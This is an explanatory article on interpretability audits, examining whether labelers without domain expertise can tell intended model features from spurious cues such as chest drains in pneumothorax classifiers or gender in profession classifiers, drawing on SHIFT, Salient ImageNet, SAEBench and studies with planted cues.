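# Judging whether a model's internal feature is the intended one without expertise in its domain

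## The judgement an overseer is asked to make about a feature

Interpretability research tries to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their answers. Many of its methods break a network's internal activity into features, which are directions or units whose activity tracks some property of the input, such as a topic in a text or a shape in an X-ray. In a feature audit, a labeler, who may be a person or an AI system, says what each feature detects and whether the model ought to rely on it. The overseer, whoever is responsible for the model, then acts on that verdict. The labeler and overseer are sometimes the same person. It is least clear how far to trust the verdict when the labeler does not know the subject the model works on.

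A well-documented case involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up plainly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The team then measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It was 0.94 for pneumothorax cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall AUROC of 0.87 matched published results and did not reveal this gap, because 80% of the pneumothorax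 cases in the test set had a drain.

The network had learned, in large part, to detect the treatment. This is of little help with untreated cases, which are the life-threatening ones.

Newer models still show the problem, to varying degrees. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six models trained on paired images and text, and all six did worse on images without drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap in one such model, 0.840 against 0.812. But some of their drain labels were wrong, so the gap is hard to interpret. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a classifier on data in which three quarters of the pneumothorax images contained a drain and three quarters of the others did not. They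 tested it only on images that showed a drain or a pneumothorax but not both. Its AUROC was 0.23, far worse than guessing, because it mostly ranked healthy patients with drains above sick patients without them.

The drain is a spurious cue, a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not a legitimate basis for the answer. An intended feature is one the people responsible for the task would accept as a legitimate basis. An obvious candidate for pneumothorax is the visible edge of the lung where it has come away from the chest wall.

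### What a labeler has to go on

A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, its activations. Single numbers in these lists rarely have a readable meaning, so researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite them. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder produces

x ≈ b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + f₃(x)v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed direction, each f(x) is a number for how active that feature is on this input, and b is a constant. Training rewards a close reconstruction and limits how many features are active at once, so the autoencoder describes each input with a few features from a very large set. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built autoencoders for a small language model with 64 times as many features as the vector had entries. The reconstruction still missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and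 labelers never see the part it missed.

The list of features to inspect for any one task can be short. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten features, which a person could inspect in an afternoon, were enough to recover 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on downstream tasks.

But the features come without names, so the labeler has to rely on indirect evidence, usually starting with the top-activating examples, the inputs on which the feature is most active. Marks and colleagues read the passages of text that activated each feature most strongly, together with the words whose probability changed most when they ablated the feature (switched it off). For images, a heatmap can mark the region responsible. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) trained a network to predict a patient's sex, and for a female patient the heatmap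 concentrated on breast tissue and the shoulder blades. The labeler can also be a language model, as in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which used one to score chest X-ray features for spuriousness.

A labeler may also receive an automatic text label. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, made such labels for 16,299 features of a model that writes radiology reports. For each feature, a general-purpose language model read 50 samples, half of which activated the feature strongly and half not at all, and wrote a short description as its label. The researchers scored each label by having a language model use it to predict whether the feature would be active on up to 200 new samples. The label "Descriptions of findings related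 to chest tube placement or removal" had an F1 score of 0.96, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

Only 1.8% of the features had labels that scored above 0.75, and 46% had labels that scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing. The labels also tended to be too broad. The researchers gave the language model that wrote them only text, because they doubted that it could read X-rays reliably. An overseer who reads such a label without its score could easily mistake a guess for a finding.

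Even with a perfect label for a feature, an overseer must still judge whether the model should be using it for its task. A chest-tube feature belongs in a model that writes radiology reports, because those reports are supposed to mention chest tubes. The same feature is a warning sign in a pneumothorax classifier, because chest tubes are a treatment for pneumothorax and the model may be detecting the treatment instead of the condition.

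### What the overseer does with the verdict

The overseer keeps a feature if the labeler approves it, and otherwise can switch it off inside the network while leaving the rest of the model in place. Retraining is slower and may not fully remove the model's reliance on a rejected feature. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, trained a detector on images in which annotators had outlined the detached edge of the lung. In an earlier version, with outlines on only about half of the positive images, AUROC was 0.601 for cases without a chest tube and 0.767 for cases with one. In the final version, with outlines on all of them, the figures were 0.831 and 0.892. The gap shrank but remained, and the final version also used images from more hospitals, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

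Kina and Petersen corrected the network's scores separately for patients with and without drains, without changing the network. This raised AUROC on the disagreeing images from 0.23 to 0.73, so the network already contained information about the disease itself. The correction works only if someone knows whether each new patient has a drain.

The overseer can also reject the model or narrow its use. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) let clinicians direct a coding agent that builds medical classifiers. The usage guidance for the resulting pneumothorax model includes a warning that nobody has validated it for patients who already have a drain.

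### Identification and legitimacy

An overseer has to judge what property a feature responds to (identification) and whether that property is a proper basis for the task (legitimacy). The overseer can get either judgement wrong while getting the other right.

A layperson looking at the top-activating examples of the drain feature would see a pale tube running across the chest in each image, with the heatmap lit up along it. They would correctly conclude that the feature detects a tube, but whether the model should use the tube is a separate question. Using it might seem reasonable to them, because sick people have tubes in them. A radiologist would also know that this tube usually goes in after someone has already found the pneumothorax.

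There is decent evidence that people without medical training can recognise tubes in chest X-rays. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) had two such people mark tubes in X-rays. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.72 between their drain labels and one dataset's existing labels, which the researchers class as substantial. For tracheostomy tubes it was 0.91. A drain detector trained on the non-experts' labels reached an AUROC of about 0.90 when tested against a radiologist's labels. However, the two non-experts had first read medical literature and tutorials, and they knew they were looking for tubes.

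Other properties are much harder to identify. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists things that AI models mistake for a pneumothorax, including rib edges, skin folds and the tubes. To an untrained eye, a feature that responds to the edge of a collapsed lung and one that responds to skin folds may both seem to respond to thin curved lines. In this case the layperson fails to identify the feature, and so cannot judge whether it is legitimate.

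The two failures call for different help. One sentence from a radiologist would probably correct the layperson's verdict on the drain, because the layperson is missing a fact that anyone can understand. But no single sentence can teach someone to tell a lung edge from a skin fold. Knowledge about drains is also useful in building models. When clinicians working with Zhao and colleagues' agent supplied what they knew about drains, the partial correlation used to measure the classifier's reliance on the shortcut fell from 0.53 to 0.07.

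### Four outcomes, and who pays for the errors

Whatever route the labeler takes, the verdict on a feature ends in one of four ways.

| | The feature is a spurious cue | The feature is intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Labeler flags it** | Spurious cue flagged: the overseer can act on the drain feature | Intended feature removed: the model loses real evidence, such as the lung edge |
| **Labeler passes it** | Spurious cue missed: the model goes on detecting drains | Intended feature kept |

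A labeler's sensitivity is the share of spurious features they flag, and their specificity is the share of intended features they leave alone. Both matter, because a labeler who flags everything has perfect sensitivity, but removing every flagged feature would leave the overseer with no model.

When the labeler misses the drain feature, the first people harmed are patients with an untreated pneumothorax. The model gives them low scores, and if the hospital uses those scores to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, these patients wait longest. Patients who have a drain but no remaining pneumothorax get scores that are too high. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a model's confidence in the disease was higher whenever a drain was present, for both sexes and whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Overseers are misled too, because the model's overall test score looks fine.

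When the labeler wrongly removes an intended feature, the harm is more widespread, because the model becomes less reliable for every patient whose disease shows up mainly through that feature. For example, a layperson might mistake the faint line of the lung edge for a scanning artefact and remove the feature that detects it.

The ordinary test score probably would not expose the mistake, because a drop does not show which kind of feature the overseer has removed. The score would fall if the overseer switched off the lung-edge feature, and it would probably also fall if they switched off the drain feature, because so many of the positive test cases have drains.

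The two errors are seldom equally harmful, and people who agree on how harmful each one is can still act on that judgement strangely. Zhao and colleagues' agent ranked a missed case as worse than a false alarm in the guidance it wrote for its pneumothorax model. It then gave this ranking as the reason for a default threshold that favours avoiding false alarms and catches only about 60% of cases.

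### Why "intended" needs a task and a norm

A chest drain is a bad basis for finding new cases of pneumothorax in an emergency department, but it is excellent evidence when a hospital wants to search its archive for patients it has already treated for the condition. Nothing inside the network differs between the two situations, so the labeler has to know what the model is for to judge whether it should use the drain.

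Researchers do not share one standard. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews how 287 papers use the word "spurious". Only 4% used it in the statistical sense of a correlation that is not causal. In 44% it meant that the correlation fails to hold on new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does harm, and in 18% that a human would not use it. (A paper could count under more than one meaning.) The same feature can meet one of these standards and fail another. The drain may go on predicting pneumothorax at every hospital that treats the condition in the same way, and so hold up on new data, while the model still fails the patients who most need it.

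A patient's sex is a harder case than the drain. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so a classifier that returned the same share of positive results for both would be a poor one, as Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* They also cite a lower bound on the resulting error. Suppose a disease affects a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of another, and the model must call the same share q of each group positive. Its error rate in each group is at least the difference between q and that group's true share, so the two error rates add up to at least |p₁ − p₂|. If the disease affects 10% of one group and 2% of the other, their sum is at least 8 percentage points, however good the images are. A labeler who flags every feature related to sex, on the principle that medicine should treat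 everyone alike, could push a model towards such errors.

In other tasks the same information is a shortcut. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) found that classifiers trained to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans picked up sex as a shortcut when the training sets had deliberately unequal numbers of men and women. Much of the link between sex and diagnosis came from how the researchers had assembled the data, so relying on it would mislead a clinic with a different mix of patients. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that using age, sex or race could be justifiable when the attribute is correlated with disease risk in the population the model will serve. To apply this rule, a labeler needs to know the epidemiology of the disease and where the model will run, and a heatmap over breast tissue shows neither.

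The rule also leaves room for disagreement among people who have all the facts. A correlation between race and disease risk may be real in a given population and still reflect unequal access to care, and a hospital may decide that its model should not use it. An epidemiologist can determine whether the correlation exists, but the people responsible for the task decide whether the model may use it. A labeler who hasn't been told their decision can identify the feature correctly and still give the wrong verdict.

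## Judging features when everyday knowledge is enough

People can judge some features without specialist knowledge. Anyone who reads English can tell that a feature responds to words like "she" and "née", and most people would agree that a program for identifying someone's profession shouldn't rely on it. The best-known success in sorting a model's features by hand involves features like this one.

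### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues used their autoencoders to test SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method in which a person inspects the features behind a classifier's answers and switches off those irrelevant to its task. They used Bias in Bios, a public collection of professional biographies that records each person's profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every training answer right by learning either profession or gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

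The classifier was a single linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and it mostly learned gender. On the balanced set, its output matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, was 24%.

The team then looked for the features responsible. Let m be the classifier's loss on a biography, −log of the probability it gives to the correct label, so that lower is better. The effect of a feature f is

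effect of f = m(with f set to 0) − m(with f left alone)

A large positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Calculating the effects exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature, so the team estimated them all together from gradients and kept the 67 features whose effect was large in either direction.

The researchers went through the 67 features by hand, looking at the passages in a large general text collection that activated each one most strongly and at the effects of ablating it. They rejected one feature because it responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" more likely. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 features irrelevant to the task and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear layer on the original biographies of male professors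 and female nurses.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 hand-picked features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 hand-picked features off, last layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features off, picked using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

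Profession accuracy rose from 62% to 89%, and then to 93% with retraining, which matches a classifier trained on balanced data. The retraining result is decent evidence that the labelers missed little. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in the retraining data, so the new layer could easily have relied on gender again if strong gender features had remained. Instead, its gender accuracy was 52%, close to chance.

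To test the human verdicts, Marks and colleagues compared them with a selection made without human judgement. They used the true gender labels of the balanced set to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, and switched those off instead. They call this comparison the "skyline" because it uses information an overseer would not normally have. Switching off the features chosen by hand gave the same profession accuracy (88.5%) and a higher worst-group accuracy (76%, against 63% for the skyline), so the skyline is not a strict upper limit. This may be because some features with a large effect on gender predictions also carry information about profession, and a person would keep those.

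This is a strong result for a method that used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. But the labelers were the researchers who had built the training data so that gender would be the cue, so they must have expected to find it. The accuracy figures also reflect all the verdicts together. A few wrong verdicts on weak features would barely change them, so they don't measure the labelers' sensitivity or specificity.

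The method also needs features that people can interpret. Marks and colleagues tried to repeat the exercise with the model's individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. In a separate exercise, raters gave features from this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, and neurons from the same task an average of 36. The raters were machine learning researchers, so the scores may overstate how well an ordinary reader could do. Even these raters tended to describe a feature by subject matter, such as politics, when it responded to a grammatical form, such as plural nouns. That mistake hardly matters when the spurious cue is gender, but it could matter if the cue were a writing habit.

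Everyday knowledge can also be used earlier, to choose the classifier's inputs. As a baseline, the team listed 20 keywords for the two professions, such as "patient", "clinic" and "tenure", and trained a classifier whose only input was how closely each biography matched them. It reached 83% on profession and 68% on the worst group. This required knowing what nurses and professors do, but not inspecting any features. Inspecting features worked better here, perhaps because it left the classifier with useful evidence that the keywords missed.

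### Photographs and the "part of the object" rule

Crowd workers had already made such judgments on a much larger scale. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) studied classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly animals and everyday objects. The features they examined were neurons in the second-to-last layer of a network. They chose a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input because this training makes neurons easier to interpret.

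The network had 2,048 of these neurons, too many to inspect for every class, so Singla and Feizi scored each neuron's importance to a class. The score was the neuron's average activity on images the network assigned to that class, multiplied by the weight connecting the neuron to the class's output. They took the five highest-scoring neurons for each of 232 classes, giving 1,160 feature-class pairs.

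For each pair, a worker saw the five images that activated the feature most, heatmaps marking the responsible region in red, and versions of the images altered to exaggerate whatever the feature detected. The worker also saw the name of the class, a broader category, a dictionary-style definition, links to Wikipedia and three sample photographs. Many people could not picture some ImageNet classes, such as the water ouzel and the ruffed grouse, but the task only required knowing what the class looks like, which a worker could learn from this material in a minute.

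The worker then said whether the red region was on part of the main object, on some other object or on the background. They also gave a reason and rated their confidence. Five workers answered for each pair, and a feature counted as spurious if most of them chose the background or another object. By this rule, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one.

Other networks also relied heavily on some of these features. A standard classifier recognised 95% of drakes (male ducks). When Singla and Feizi added noise to the image regions corresponding to any one of the class's spurious features, such as the water, its accuracy on drakes fell by more than 40 percentage points. Adding noise to the regions corresponding to any one of the intended features, such as the bird's head, lowered it by less than 5 points.

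But the study has no independent correct answers to check the verdicts against. In a follow-up, workers compared heatmaps from a wider range of images and agreed that the heatmaps showed the same thing throughout for 152 of the 160 spurious features. This supports the identifications, but whether each feature was a proper basis for its class still rests on the majority vote.

Singla and Feizi settled on the wording of this question after a first attempt failed. They had defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers applied that definition correctly and called a dog's limbs spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. Following it would have meant rejecting good evidence, so the researchers replaced it with the question about the main object, under which limbs are not spurious.

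The new question is about location, so a worker can answer it by checking whether the red patch falls on the dog, without any view on what a classifier should use. This works because an ImageNet class is nearly always a kind of object, anyone can see the object's outline, and whatever makes the picture a picture of a dog lies inside that outline.

There are exceptions even among photographs. All five features for the class "space bar" were judged spurious, but people would also struggle to recognise a space bar without the keyboard around it. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the study to all 1,000 classes and found that 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs were spurious. They point out that a flame is not part of a matchstick but is good evidence of one, especially when its glare hides the stick.

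They also found a single feature, probably a mountain detector, that workers had judged spurious for the Alpine ibex, the marmot and the ski, and legitimate for the mountain, the valley and the volcano. The workers could get this right because they always judged a feature together with a class. As with the chest drain, the same identification could lead to opposite verdicts depending on the task, but here the workers could learn all they needed to know about the task from the class name.

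On a chest X-ray, the location question would give erratic answers. Workers would probably call a chest drain a separate object and flag it, even in a model that writes radiology reports. They would pass a feature that responds to skin folds, a known source of false alarms, because skin is part of the patient. In a pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the chest shows up as a dark area with no lung markings. A layperson could easily take that area for background and flag a feature that detects the disease itself. Definitions and Wikipedia links would not help much, since "pneumothorax" doesn't name an object with a visible outline.

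Singla and Feizi caution that their approach may miss cues that have no location, such as a person's gender or race, because a heatmap cannot single them out. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) partly addresses this by comparing the images that activate a feature most with those that activate it least. In a classifier that sorts photographs of celebrities by hair colour, this work found features whose heatmaps fell on faces instead of hair. The reason was not clear from the heatmaps, but the people in the most active images appeared to share a race, and those in the least active images did not belong to it. This suggested that the classifier associated brown skin with brown hair. Anyone could see this difference by comparing the two sets of images, but the same comparison would not help a layperson find a difference in scans that only a radiologist can see.

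### A benchmark that can do without the labeler

SHIFT had a second life as a way of grading autoencoders. The reasoning is that if an autoencoder separates concepts cleanly, then switching off its gender features should remove gender from a classifier and leave profession intact. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the procedure so that nobody had to read features by hand. They score an autoencoder by

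score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an ideal classifier − accuracy before)

where the ideal classifier is one trained directly on the concept of interest. A score of 0 means that switching the features off gained nothing, and a score of 1 means that it gained everything there was to gain. The original SHIFT result, before retraining, comes to (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. The skyline selection also comes to 0.86, even though it left the worst group 13 points lower, because the formula uses only average accuracy.

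The benchmark has two ways of choosing which features to switch off. One uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the labeler. It reads the five passages that activate a feature most and the words that the feature promotes, then rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each concept on a list that includes gender. This is much easier than labeling in a real audit, because somebody has already written down the cue to look for. Even so, the model's ratings agreed only moderately with the researchers' own, after the researchers had revised the instructions based on earlier disagreements. Cohen's kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The model usually erred by rating a feature as unrelated to a concept when it was related.

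The other way is to train a second classifier to predict the spurious label, here gender, and switch off the features that contribute most to its predictions, which requires no labeler. This is the skyline from the original experiment, and it has become the main method. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included the test in a standard suite and ran it on more than 200 autoencoders. They present it as a measure of whether a small group of features captures a concept completely and separates it from other concepts.

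In the 2024 work, scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at r = 0.81 across autoencoders. That is a fair reason to drop the filter when comparing autoencoders, since the version without it takes seconds. The correlation is not evidence that the language model judges features well, because a judge that approved every candidate feature would leave all the scores unchanged and produce a perfect correlation.

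The benchmark score also doesn't depend on which concept is the legitimate one. With Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, the classifier trained on male professors and female nurses relied mostly on profession, which is what an overseer would want. This left little gender bias to remove, so the researchers reversed the test and switched off profession features to make the classifier better at predicting gender. In the best case, gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83% while profession accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. This is a sensible test of how well an autoencoder separates two concepts, but a high score can come from removing exactly the features that a competent labeler would have kept.

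Low scores are no more informative about labelers. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) used the benchmark to compare ways of combining several autoencoders, testing four pairs of professions. It used the gender labels to help pick 20 features, with no labeler involved. The scores ran from 0.003 to 0.066, so even the best combination achieved less than 7% of the possible gain. Since the gender labels guided the selection, the likelier explanation is that these autoencoders, which covered a single layer of the model, spread gender over many more than 20 features. Marks and colleagues, by comparison, had autoencoders throughout the model and switched off 55 features.

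A test of labelers would need to give different people or AI systems the same autoencoder and candidate features, let them choose which features to switch off, and compare their choices with a selection based on the true labels. The original skyline comparison comes closest to this, but it had only one team of labelers, and that team knew the cue.

More recent work casts doubt on whether the benchmark measures even what it was designed to measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features, so he could directly measure how well each autoencoder recovered them. He also built a perfect autoencoder from the true features. With ten features switched off, 11 of the 35 autoencoders he had trained scored higher than the perfect one. With 50 or more switched off, better autoencoders tended to score lower. On a real language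 model, two of four autoencoders scored worse as training continued, even with only ten features switched off. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the benchmark.

His findings don't undermine the original SHIFT experiment, because Marks and colleagues directly measured the accuracy of one particular classifier. But the findings do mean that a good benchmark score isn't proof that an autoencoder's features are easy to sort into intended and spurious ones.

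### Passing the question to a language model

Someone still has to decide which cues a model should ignore, which Wang and colleagues give as a reason for keeping a person involved. They also describe ways to automate the work when cost matters more. Recent projects have automated more of it, though they differ in how much of the final judgment they leave to people.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes an edit to CLIP, a model trained on paired images and text. The researchers tested the edit on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a spurious cue because a classifier can tell waterbirds from landbirds by looking for water. The model's 4,096 components were too many to check by hand, so an automatic method described each one with a short list of concepts. GPT-5-mini then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each list related to "background" or "location", and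 the researchers switched off every component that scored 3 or more. GPT-5-mini only had to identify components related to these properties, because the researchers had already decided that background and location were not legitimate cues when they wrote its instructions.

*Less is Enough* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge which autoencoder features were relevant to a task. The model read the ten passages that activated each feature most and answered "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No" according to criteria that people had written. It had no list of forbidden cues, so it had to decide more for itself. A feature counted as irrelevant if it had no clear connection in meaning to the task. The researchers checked the model's annotations against human judgement.

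SHIFT's labelers also judged features by their relevance to the task. Relevance is a good proxy for legitimacy in the case of professors and nurses, because being a woman is not part of a nurse's job. But a chest drain is relevant to the disease it treats, so a labeler who applied the same rule correctly would wrongly keep the drain feature.

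## Noticing a cue that nobody has named in advance

Marks and colleagues knew to look for gender, but the overseer of a real model seldom knows in advance which cue to look for. Every radiologist knows what a chest drain is for, yet only a review of the pneumothorax network's errors revealed that it relied on drains. Once someone has pointed out the problem, even a layperson can look for drains in the evidence about another model. A labeler can therefore know the domain without knowing about a particular cue, and vice versa.

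Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much it matters to know the cue. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis. The model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray, which nobody has told her about.

### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

The team used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray (bone age), grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart. In each task they added a meaningless cue to the training images of one class, either a text tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. In the bone-age task the cue marked the pre-puberty class, so a network could recognise that class from the cue alone.

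A network trained on such images might still ignore the cue, so the team checked. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network had assigned to some other class. Then they added the cue and counted how many images the network moved to the cue's class. They call this share the spurious score:

spurious score = P(model chooses the cue's class once the cue is added | it chose another class before)

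A model scores 0.9 if adding the tag makes it reclassify 90 out of 100 such hands as pre-puberty. The team called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

Planting the cue gave Adebayo and colleagues an independent correct answer for each model, which Singla and Feizi did not have for their photographs. It also settled in advance whether the cue was legitimate, since nobody would defend a text tag as evidence of a child's age. They accept that deciding whether a naturally occurring cue is spurious takes domain expertise. Researchers now also plant flaws to score AI auditors, as in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026).

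### What the explanations revealed

The first tests involved no human viewers. The team compared heatmaps using SSIM, an index of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

- Known cue: a spurious model's heatmap for an image with the cue, against an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. A high value is good, because a person who suspects the tag and looks at a tagged image will see it lit up.
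- Unknown cue: a spurious model's heatmap against a normal model's, for images without the cue. A high value is bad, because the faulty model gives the viewer no reason for suspicion.
- False alarm: the same two models, for images with the cue. A high value is again bad, because the normal model looks as guilty as the spurious one.

These are the bone-age results for two of the four heatmap methods:

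| Comparison | Tag, SmoothGrad | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur, SmoothGrad | Blur, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue (high is good) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Unknown cue (high is bad) | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (high is bad) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Heatmaps worked reasonably well for confirming a suspicion that a model relied on the tag. They did badly on the blur even when the cue was known, perhaps because a heatmap can mark the background but cannot show that its blurriness matters. They also gave false alarms. On tagged images, heatmaps from the normal models, which did not rely on the tag, had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses it.

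The unknown-cue results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal the tag to someone who doesn't suspect it. But for three of the four methods, the similarity between the spurious model's heatmaps and the normal model's was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did look different. Only Guided Backprop, at 0.75, clearly fits the conclusion. It would help to know how similar the heatmaps of two normal models are, since we should expect some difference from training alone. The conclusion is still plausible in practice, because an overseer usually has no normal model for comparison.

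The other explanation methods also depended on knowing the cue. TCAV measures how sensitive a model's answer is to a concept, which the user defines by supplying example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the team supplied examples of them, but did poorly on the blur. When the team compared only the scores for anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they could not statistically distinguish spurious models from normal ones. They also tried a method that proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

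Another method ranks the training images by their influence on a given answer. It can expose the tag if the viewer picks a tagged test image and notices that the top-ranked training images have tags too. A viewer who misses this may trust the faulty model more, because more of its top-ranked images belong to the correct class.

### Viewers with and without a warning

The team then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants judged dog-breed classifiers, rating from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV concept scores, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. Their median ratings were:

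| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who were not warned did not reject the spurious model under any method. When participants were warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2.

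The explanations helped unwarned participants somewhat. Those who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the spurious model a point below the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same. But the lower rating was still a 3, the middle of the scale, and an overseer who gave a model that rating might well deploy it.

It is also unclear how the warning helped. Among participants who saw concept scores, it lowered the median rating of both models by one point, so the gap between them stayed the same. The warning seems to have made participants more suspicious in general rather than better at telling the models apart, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to confirm this. If so, a warning would raise a labeler's sensitivity but lower their specificity.

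This part of the work used no medical images or specialists, so it is not direct evidence about radiologists or about laypeople judging X-rays. It does show that familiarity with a subject isn't enough. Most people know what a dog looks like and would agree that a text tag is not part of one, yet the unwarned participants still did not reject the faulty model. Specialists may have the same problem, since clinicians in a separate trial also followed deliberately biased models.

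A warning can work well when it names the exact cue and the explanation is good. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) trained one image classifier to rely on a thick black border and another to ignore it. They asked crowd workers whether the border had affected each prediction, with 25 workers for each explanation method. Workers who saw the researchers' concept-based explanations, which combine example images with a heatmap for each concept, correctly said yes 89% of the time and correctly said no 73% of the time. The figures were 75% and 53% with Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, and 54% and 50% with Integrated Gradients, another heatmap method, which is about the same as guessing. Workers who saw Integrated Gradients were nonetheless the most confident, at about 77%.

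The researchers told these workers about the border in advance and asked only whether the model used it, not whether it should. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this prior knowledge may have affected the results and that future studies should test its effect separately.

### Information that viewers do not extract

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, that explanations contain much more information about spurious cues than people get out of them. They replaced the human viewer with a trained classifier. They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in simple images of shapes, and for each cue trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each type, then judged from single explanations whether each of the remaining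 60 networks relied on the cue. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, with 0.5 equal to guessing.

On the 3dshapes image set, the classifier was 99% to 100% accurate when it used heatmaps. Its accuracy was at least 98% even for images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to its class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would reveal the cue's influence on the model. On a set of flatter shapes, accuracy with heatmaps was 72% to 83%.

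They also criticise the earlier measures. When they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise, the known-cue measure still gave a near-perfect 0.965, while their own score fell to 0.51. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had found almost no similarity between two images of random noise. The index evidently depends heavily on the images and settings, which is a reason not to rely on the exact values in the bone-age table.

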